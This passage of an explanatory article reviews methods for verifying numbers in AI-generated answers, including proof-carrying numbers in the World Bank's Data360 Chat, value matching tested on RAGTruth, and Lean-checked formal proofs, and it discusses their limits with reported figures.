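The proofs are short because these properties follow almost directly from the design. They assume the software works as described, and they guarantee only agreement with the record, which may be wrong. An optional extension uses digital signatures to detect tampering with records, but a signature cannot show that the original figure was right.

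The proofs also don't cover how many numbers the model will tag. A system whose model never tags anything would satisfy all five properties without verifying any numbers. Solatorio reports that "early experiments" suggest models can tag numbers with "reasonable recall", but gives no rates.

The World Bank offers the method as an option in its data chatbot, Data360 Chat. The chatbot's documentation, *Data AI Chatbot*, describes the badges but doesn't report how many numbers the model tags or how many fail the check. The World Bank's blog post *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* acknowledges that models may ignore the tagging instructions. It also promises proof for every number an AI produces, but untagged numbers have none.

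A number that a model writes itself can be badly wrong. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a paper about an AI agent for assessing connections to the power grid, reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave the capacity of a connection point as "approximately 127 MW" without using the tool that calculates it. The verified limit was 3.9 MW. Solatorio's system would show the 127 without a mark, and the reader would have to notice that the mark was missing. No one seems to have tested whether readers would.

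### Matching values on RAGTruth

When the source is ordinary text, software can search it for each value instead of looking up a record. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues at FlowX.AI, which sells AI systems to businesses, tested this approach in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026). They used RAGTruth, a collection of responses from older models in which people marked the unsupported passages. Their test program accepted exact matches, similar strings and values that followed from arithmetic, then flagged responses whose values matched the source poorly.

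The table covers the 2,700 test responses, 900 for each task. The paper reports the program's F1 scores, and the remaining columns follow from other rates in the paper.

| Task | Responses with a hallucination | Responses flagged | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from structured data | 64% | 94% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Summarizing | 23% | 40% | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Answering questions | 18% | 78% | 0.34 | 0.30 |
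| All tasks | 35% | 71% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

On structured data, the method flagged nearly every response, and its detection score was no better than that of a program that flags all of them, although Răduță and colleagues call it a strong detector there. The scores it gave individual responses were still somewhat informative. In random pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful response, the hallucinated one got the worse score 67% of the time on structured data and about 57% on the other two tasks, compared with 50% by chance.

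A language model acting as judge did much better, at about 84% to 85% across all tasks. Averaging its score with the matching score made the result slightly worse.

These results fall far short of the "zero hallucination" in the paper's title. If the half of the responses with the worst matching scores were withheld, 24% of the rest would still contain hallucinations, down from 35%. The researchers use "zero hallucination" to mean that the system around a model keeps the model's errors contained, and they state that "containment is not elimination". Their program was also a simplified version of one part of the company's system.

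The human labels cover every kind of hallucination, so the test doesn't directly measure how well matching catches wrong numbers. A response could fail because of an invented opinion even if it contains no wrong numbers.

### A verified 30% in the wrong sentence

Even if the software handles every value correctly, the model can put a verified number in a false sentence. Each sentence below could contain the invented trial's 30% and a link to the correct record.

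| Sentence | What is wrong | Field that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| "30% of all 240 participants had side effects on the drug" | Denominator | Group: the 120 people on the drug |
| "30% of adults on the drug reported side effects" | Population | Age: over 65 |
| "In 2023, 30% of those on the drug reported side effects" | Period | Year: 2024 |

Solatorio's records already include the year, but the matching rules compare only values, so the software would mark the 30% in the 2023 sentence as verified. A reader could catch the error by opening the link, but participants in the SymGen study found no more errors with such links than without them.

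More detailed records make it possible to check more of the sentence. The World Bank's *Data360 MCP*, a service that supplies official figures to AI systems, can filter data by country, year, sex, age and urban or rural area. The period is the easiest part to match to a record because years are simple to compare. The population can be matched the same way if the record has a code for the group. The denominator is harder to match because it often appears only in the indicator's written definition. An unemployment rate, for example, is a share of the labor force, not of the whole population.

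Describing these fields to a model helps it choose the right figure. Necula (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions with data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The model attempted each question three times in each condition. It selected the wrong slice of the data, such as the wrong population group, in 39 of 90 runs without a description of the dataset's codes and units, and in 4 of 90 with one. Completely correct answers rose from 25 to 46 with the description, and to 69 when the model could retry after a program failed. Even then, more than a fifth of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer without warning.

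A model that has been told about a field can still write a sentence that doesn't match it. One solution is for software to insert the context with the value, for example "30% of the 120 people over 65 on the drug". SymGen's references can already insert names as well as numbers. Software could also fill in whole sentences from fixed templates, which can rule out such errors, but templates take a lot of work to write and tend to sound mechanical.

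Another solution is to translate the whole claim into a formal statement and check that statement. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a system in which software first retrieves values from a table. The model must then prove its answer from those values, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects the proof. When the formal version of each question was ready in advance, the system answered all 120 questions correctly. The same model with the same tools but no proofs answered 114 correctly.

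Translating the question into a formal statement is still the weak point. When the models had to do this themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 84.2% of the questions correctly and a Claude Opus model 87.5%. Sonnet's formal statement misrepresented the question in 3.3% of cases, and Opus's did in 1.7%. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it answers the question asked. Most of the other failures were ambiguous questions or cases in which the system gave no answer.

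### Sources without data records

News articles, scientific papers and the commentary in annual reports mostly give their figures in prose, so someone has to create the records first. If a model creates them, it can make the same mistakes as when it writes a summary. For example, if it recorded the 30% as a share of all participants, the display software would mark "30% of all participants" as verified, making the error look more trustworthy.

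Searching the prose directly avoids the need to create records, but a long document contains too many possible matches. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) describes a check that looked for the origin of figures in answers about financial filings. It caught 57.4% of wrong answers when it searched a limited part of the filing, but only 3.6% when it searched the whole filing.

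People can check the records by hand, and Ren proposes checking the interpretation of each source once and then reusing it for every claim. That makes much more sense for an official statistic that thousands of answers will cite than for a news article that someone summarizes once. Ren also suggests that publishers could attach formal versions of their main claims to their documents so that nobody else has to reconstruct them.
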